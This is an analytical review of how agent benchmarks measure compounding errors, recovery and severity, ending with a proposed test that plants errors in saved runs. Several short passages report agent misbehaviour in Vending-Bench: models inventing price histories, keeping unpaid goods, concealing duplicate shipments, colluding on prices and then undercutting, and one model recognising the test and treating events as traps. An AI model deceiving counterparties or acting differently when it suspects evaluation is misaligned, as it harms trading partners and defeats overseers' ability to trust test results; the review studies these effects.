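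Agents with the same time horizon can fail for different reasons. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. It might have a 10% chance of making a fatal error in each hour of work, since 0.9 to the power 8 is about 0.43. It might instead make no random errors but lack a skill that 10% of the one-hour tasks and 57% of the eight-hour tasks require. Or it might have all the skills but sometimes make a small early mistake that spoils everything after it.

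However, the remedies would differ. More training in the missing skill would help the agent that lacks it and do almost nothing for the others. Checking each result before building on it would mainly help the agent whose early mistakes spread.

The rising trend is ambiguous for the same reason. An agent can halve its rate of lasting errors by making half as many errors or by halving the share that it fails to repair. If the hazard is constant, either change would double its time horizon. A longer horizon is progress either way, but it doesn't show whether the agent is making fewer errors or repairing more of them.

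## Which agent tests capture compounding errors, and what would a better one look like?

To show whether errors compound, a test has to reveal four things beyond whether each run passed or failed.

1. How the error rate changes when tasks get longer but no harder.
2. Whether the agent recovers after something has gone wrong.
3. How severe the failures are. A missing paragraph and a deleted database can both count as one failed task.
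4. Whether customers, suppliers or other agents react to what the agent does, because their reactions can enlarge an error or expose it.

The test also has to be closed-loop, since an agent that only sees recorded situations never meets the results of its own mistakes.

### Why succeeding every time isn't the same as recovering

Most benchmarks report *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A company that uses an agent for the same job every day may care more about *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, cite results from τ-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated customers. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in 61% of single attempts but had a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task.

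If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, much like the agents in METR's data.

Pass^k measures repeatability, because every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the task and an error in one attempt can't affect the next. Steps in a run share a state, so pass^k doesn't capture how errors compound between them, even though its formula for equal and independent attempts, *p* to the power *k*, looks like the one for a run of *n* steps. An agent that makes five mistakes in every run and repairs them all has a pass^k of 100%, and so does an agent that never makes a mistake, but the two would behave very differently if given a task that already contained a mistake.

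### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured more than whether agents succeed. They borrowed four properties from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and split them into twelve metrics.

| Property | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, use them in the same order, and cost about the same |
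| Robustness | How well accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent passes, and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

The metrics are meant to separate reliability from accuracy. For example, if an agent passes a task in a share *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². Five passes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures out of five also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time.

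They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and GAIA. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require browsing, running code and reading files, but only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models estimated their chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules, but they remained inconsistent from one run to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

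Part of the slow progress may come from how Rabanser and colleagues built the overall score. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so those could hardly improve. The overall score also leaves out safety, where newer models did much better. They left it out because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

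Their safety metrics do address severity. A language model checks each run for broken rules and rates the harm, which counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of tasks, with an average harm of 0.5, gets a safety score of 0.95. The judge was GPT-4o, which is much weaker than several of the agents it judged.

### What fault injection measures

The metric for tool failures comes closest to measuring recovery. Rabanser and colleagues ran the tasks normally, then again with artificial faults, and divided the success rate with faults by the normal one. An agent that passes 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95. The score is capped at 1, even if an agent does better with faults.

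The faults were fairly mild. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, but in the published pseudocode the software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30% chance of success on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only 10.5% of faults remain after all three retries, so a failure reaches the agent on about 2% of its calls. In a run of 20 calls, there is roughly a one in three chance that any failure reaches it.

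About 90% of the faults are also easy to notice, because they are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections. The rest return incomplete, malformed or empty data. None of them gives the agent a believable wrong number, which agents miss much more often than they miss error messages.

More important for compounding, a failed call leaves the state unchanged. In the first section's example, fault injection would make the command to delete dormant accounts fail, and the agent would have to try again. This wouldn't test whether the agent notices that it has deleted the wrong accounts. A high score is good evidence that an agent copes with unreliable tools, but poor evidence that it can repair its own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues list the growth of errors over long runs, and recovery from saved states, as open research questions.

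### Making a task longer without making it harder

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail and concluded that failures compound nonlinearly with task length. This is weaker evidence of compounding than it sounds, because success also falls nonlinearly when errors are independent. A more useful test would compare measured success with the curve that independent errors would produce, on tasks whose parts are equally hard.

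Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, come close to this with a benchmark called HORIZON. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website has a length of eight, even if an agent needs 50 attempts.

They then lengthen tasks in two ways. In operating systems and databases, they insert steps that no agent can skip, such as checking a file's permissions or applying another filter. On websites and with simulated robots, they join several separate tasks into one. They collect more than 3,100 trajectories from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

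Success fell slowly at first and then sharply in all four domains. It collapsed after very few added steps on web tasks and dropped steeply almost immediately on robot tasks, but held up longer on operating system and database tasks. Agents can therefore succeed reliably at a given number of steps in one domain and fail almost every time at the same number in another.

A sharp fall in success rate doesn't prove that errors compound. If an agent passes each of five separate tasks 80% of the time, and joining them changes nothing else, it should pass all five 33% of the time. That result would give no sign of compounding, even though it is far below 80%. A result of 15% would mean that joining the tasks does extra harm, perhaps because an error in one part spoils the next, or because the transcript gets too long. The falls in HORIZON would be much stronger evidence of compounding if the success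 rates were below predictions calculated this way.

### Do longer tasks fail for different reasons?

Wang and colleagues also sorted failures into seven types. In one, earlier errors accumulate, as when an agent builds a table that wrongly includes deleted records and then uses it in every later analysis. The others are poor planning, forgetting an instruction that is still in the context, losing information that no longer fits in the context, false assumptions, misread instructions and trouble with the environment.

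They conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. This is plausible, since a longer task needs a longer plan and gives the agent more to remember. But their main breakdown pools short and long tasks and groups the failures by domain, so it is better evidence that such failures are common than that their share grows with task length.

A language model assigned the failure types, and Wang and colleagues checked it against one human annotator on only 40 failed runs. That is an average of one or two runs for each combination of the seven types and four domains. The model and the annotator had a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61, so the model may have matched the annotator's judgment on cases where another expert would have disagreed.

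Even a perfect reader of transcripts would have trouble telling which errors caused later ones. If an agent forgets an instruction at step 10 and makes a bad plan at step 30, the transcript doesn't show whether the plan would have been better without the lapse. Finding out requires running the task again with the lapse removed.

### How fast does reliability decay?

Khanal and colleagues sorted 396 tasks into four groups by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, the average success rate on a single attempt was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones.

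They argue that reliability falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Their example is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks. They assume a long task has four times as many steps, so independent errors would give a 33% success rate on long tasks, but the model achieved only 22%. The same calculation gives a different result for the other models.

| Model | Short tasks, observed | Long tasks, if errors were independent | Long tasks, observed |
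|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 74.5% | 84.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.7% | 29.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 33.0% | 22.2% |
| Average of all ten | 76.3% | 45.6% | 50.5% |

Eight of the ten models did better on long tasks than predicted, so on balance the results are evidence against faster decay. But they don't rule out compounding, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can hide it, as it can in METR's data.

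The time a person needs for a task was also a poor measure of its length. A document that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same duration needs 15 to 25. On a partial-credit score, which gives weight to each subtask the agent completes, programming scores fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

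Partial credit improves on pass-or-fail scoring because finishing eight of ten subtasks is better than finishing one. But it doesn't measure the damage an agent does. An agent that completes 80% of a task and also deletes a database could still score 0.8.

Khanal and colleagues also tried to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops behaving coherently. They measured the variety of tools used in a moving window of five calls and flagged a run when the variety rose above a threshold. Under the published formula, an agent must use at least four different tools in five calls to cross that threshold. An agent that repeats one call forever would never be flagged, because its variety is zero. On very long tasks, two of the best models, DeepSeek V3 (19%) and MiniMax M2.5 (13%), were flagged most often. The researchers attribute this to the models' ambitious strategies, but the measure may just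 be flagging competent agents that use many tools.

The harness ended any run in which the agent made an identical call three times within six steps. This saved money, but it meant the study couldn't show whether the agent would have recovered from the loop by itself.

### A year of running a vending machine

Early decisions in a simulated business affect later ones in a way that separate subtasks can't reproduce. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock and sets prices, and its score is the money it has at the end. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries may arrive late, and customers may demand refunds. If the agent loses half its money to a dishonest supplier in the first week, it can afford only half as much stock in the second.

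GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench in September 2026 with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, around four times what the best model made.

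The ranking of the middle group is uncertain because each average comes from only five or six runs. Andon Labs reports an uncertainty of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5, which is more than its lead over Opus 5.5.

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it never got wholesale prices.

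A final balance doesn't show where an error began. An agent that earns $25 a day all year and one that earns $50 a day for six months and then stops selling both make about $9,100. Andon Labs also charts the daily balance, which would distinguish the two. But a fall in the balance can come weeks after its cause. An agent that forgets in March that it has already ordered drinks may order them again, run short of cash in April and miss a cheap delivery in May, which is when the chart would show a problem.

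The balance can also hide bad behaviour. In the September runs, Opus 5.5 invented price histories to get better deals, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. These tactics can raise the score, but a real supplier might sue or refuse to sell to the business again.

In another version, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. When agents compete like this, one agent's pricing mistake can set off a price war, an effect that no test with a fixed environment would reveal.

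Andon Labs has since moved to real customers with *Make Me a Million-Bench*. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, and all 15 businesses lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89, although it hadn't sold anything. Its caution limited its losses, but the ranking is weak evidence of whether it could have recovered from a mistake in a business that was making sales.

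### How the tests compare

| Test | Longer but no harder? | Recovery? | Severity? | Do others react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | No | No | No | No |
| Repeated document edits (Laban, Schnabel and Neville) | Yes, the edits repeat | Hardly | Share of content lost | No |
| Rabanser and colleagues | No | Only from failed tool calls | Yes, using an AI judge | Simulated customers |
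| Wang and colleagues | Mostly | Only as read from transcripts | No | No |
| Khanal and colleagues | No | No | Share of work missing | No |
| Andon Labs | No, always one year | Mixed into the final balance | Only as money lost | Yes |

These tests are weakest at measuring recovery. A longer test gives agents more chances to recover, but doesn't measure whether they do. In *UltraHorizon*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, for example, agents have to discover hidden rules, and the longest runs average more than 400 tool calls. People score much higher than agents, but the scores don't show whether the gap comes from early mistakes that agents never correct, from a lack of skill or from both. Luo and colleagues attribute the failures to both.

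### Planting an error on purpose

A more direct test would put an error into a run and compare what follows with the same run without it.

1. Let an agent work on a task in a simulator, and save everything at one point, including the transcript, files, databases and any simulated people.
2. Make two copies. In one, plant a realistic error, such as a wrong price or a note that calls a live server a test server.
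3. Continue both copies many times, with the same limits on steps and spending.
4. Compare the results, then repeat with other tasks, errors and starting points.

Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of runs from the clean copy and 54% from the damaged one. It then keeps 60% (54/90) of the successes expected without the error. Dividing by the clean success rate accounts for the runs the agent would have failed anyway. A weaker agent might succeed in 60% of clean runs and 45% of damaged ones, keeping 75%. It is worse at the task but copes better with that error, which a single success rate would not show.

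The comparison can also isolate the gain. If *d*, the new error that each step adds, is on average the same in both copies, subtracting the clean copy's error from the damaged copy's removes *d*. Suppose researchers plant ten wrong records, and after five steps the damaged copies average 16 more wrong records than the clean ones. The gain is then about 1.1, because 10 × 1.1⁵ is about 16. If the difference is only three records, the gain is about 0.8.

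A run can succeed without the agent noticing the error, perhaps because the wrong price belonged to a product that nobody ordered. Three measurements besides success would therefore help.

The first is the time to detection. The result has to include runs in which the agent never notices the error. If the agent notices it in 40 runs out of 100, after an average of six steps, reporting only that average would leave out the other 60 runs and make the agent seem better at detecting errors than it is.

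Researchers should also count the further errors that the planted error causes. If clean runs average two new errors over the next 50 steps and runs with the planted error average 3.5, the planted error has caused an average of 1.5 more. They should separately count the steps where the agent works correctly from a wrong number, because those steps need a corrected number, whereas new errors may require a fresh context.

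A test should also count irreversible mistakes separately. An agent may correct a price and finish its task after e-mailing the wrong price to a thousand customers. If 1% of clean runs and 9% of damaged runs contain an irreversible mistake, the error introduced in the damaged runs is dangerous even if most of them end in success.

This design could cover all four requirements. Researchers could plant the same error with 10, 50 or 200 steps left, and the clean copy would show how hard the remaining work is at each length. If the success rate with the error, as a share of the clean copy's rate, falls when more steps are left, the error is doing more harm as it has more time to spread. If that share rises, the agent is using the extra steps to repair the error. Simulated customers and rivals can react in both copies.

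Parts of this test already exist. The running-sum experiments altered a model's earlier answers and measured the effect on the next one, and the benchmark CUA-Recovery starts agents from desktops that already contain an error. The full test would introduce errors into long, realistic tasks and always include the undamaged copy for comparison.

### How many runs would it take?

With 100 runs from each copy, the 60% in the example would have a 95% interval of about 50% to 73%. With 20 runs from each, the interval would be about 39% to 92%, which is too wide to tell a robust agent from a fragile one. Vending-Bench's five or six runs per model would be far too few.

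The runs should also come from many different tasks. A thousand continuations of one saved run would measure precisely how the agent handles one wrong price in one shop, but not how it handles a wrong date or a missing file.

Rare failures take more runs to detect. As with METR's short tasks, an agent that succeeds in all of 300 independent runs could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If a company ran it 10,000 times a day, the agent could make 100 irreversible mistakes a day. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

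### Objections to planting errors

Planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make. A random wrong number is often easier to spot than a mistake that came from a reasonable misunderstanding. If a researcher changes a file but not the transcript, the agent may also notice that the two disagree, which wouldn't happen after a mistake of its own. Researchers could collect real errors from the agent's other runs and plant those, with a transcript to match. They could also find a run with a natural error and correct it in one copy. Both methods leave out errors that nobody has noticed, which may be the most harmful ones.

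Models may recognise that they are being tested, as Fable 5.2 did. If a model is equally suspicious in both copies, comparing them removes some of the effect. But the planted error may itself make the model suspicious, which would affect only the damaged copy and make the model look better at catching errors than it is in ordinary work. Testing in a real business would make this less likely, but nobody can run two copies of a real business and its customers.

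Cost is a problem only for long runs. Khanal and colleagues estimate that all their runs cost $80 to $120 in total, or at most about half a cent each. A year in Vending-Bench 2 uses many millions of tokens, and 100 runs from each of two copies would mean 200 runs instead of the usual five. Starting from a saved point in the middle avoids paying for the first half again. Stopping each copy after a fixed number of steps saves more money but misses damage that appears late, such as a cash shortage caused by an order placed months earlier.

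Rare disasters are the hardest to measure because they usually happen only when several things go wrong together. In Grigorev's accident, the agent destroyed a database after an old state file had replaced the current one. Suppose such a mix-up occurs in one run in 1,000, and the agent then destroys the data 20% of the time. The overall rate is one in 5,000, so there is a 94% chance that 300 ordinary runs would include no disasters. If researchers instead start 300 runs with the old state file already in place, they should see about 60.

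Test designers would still need records from real use to estimate how often the mix-up occurs. They also can't plant the old state file in a test until someone has thought of that possibility, and in Grigorev's case no one did until after the database was gone.
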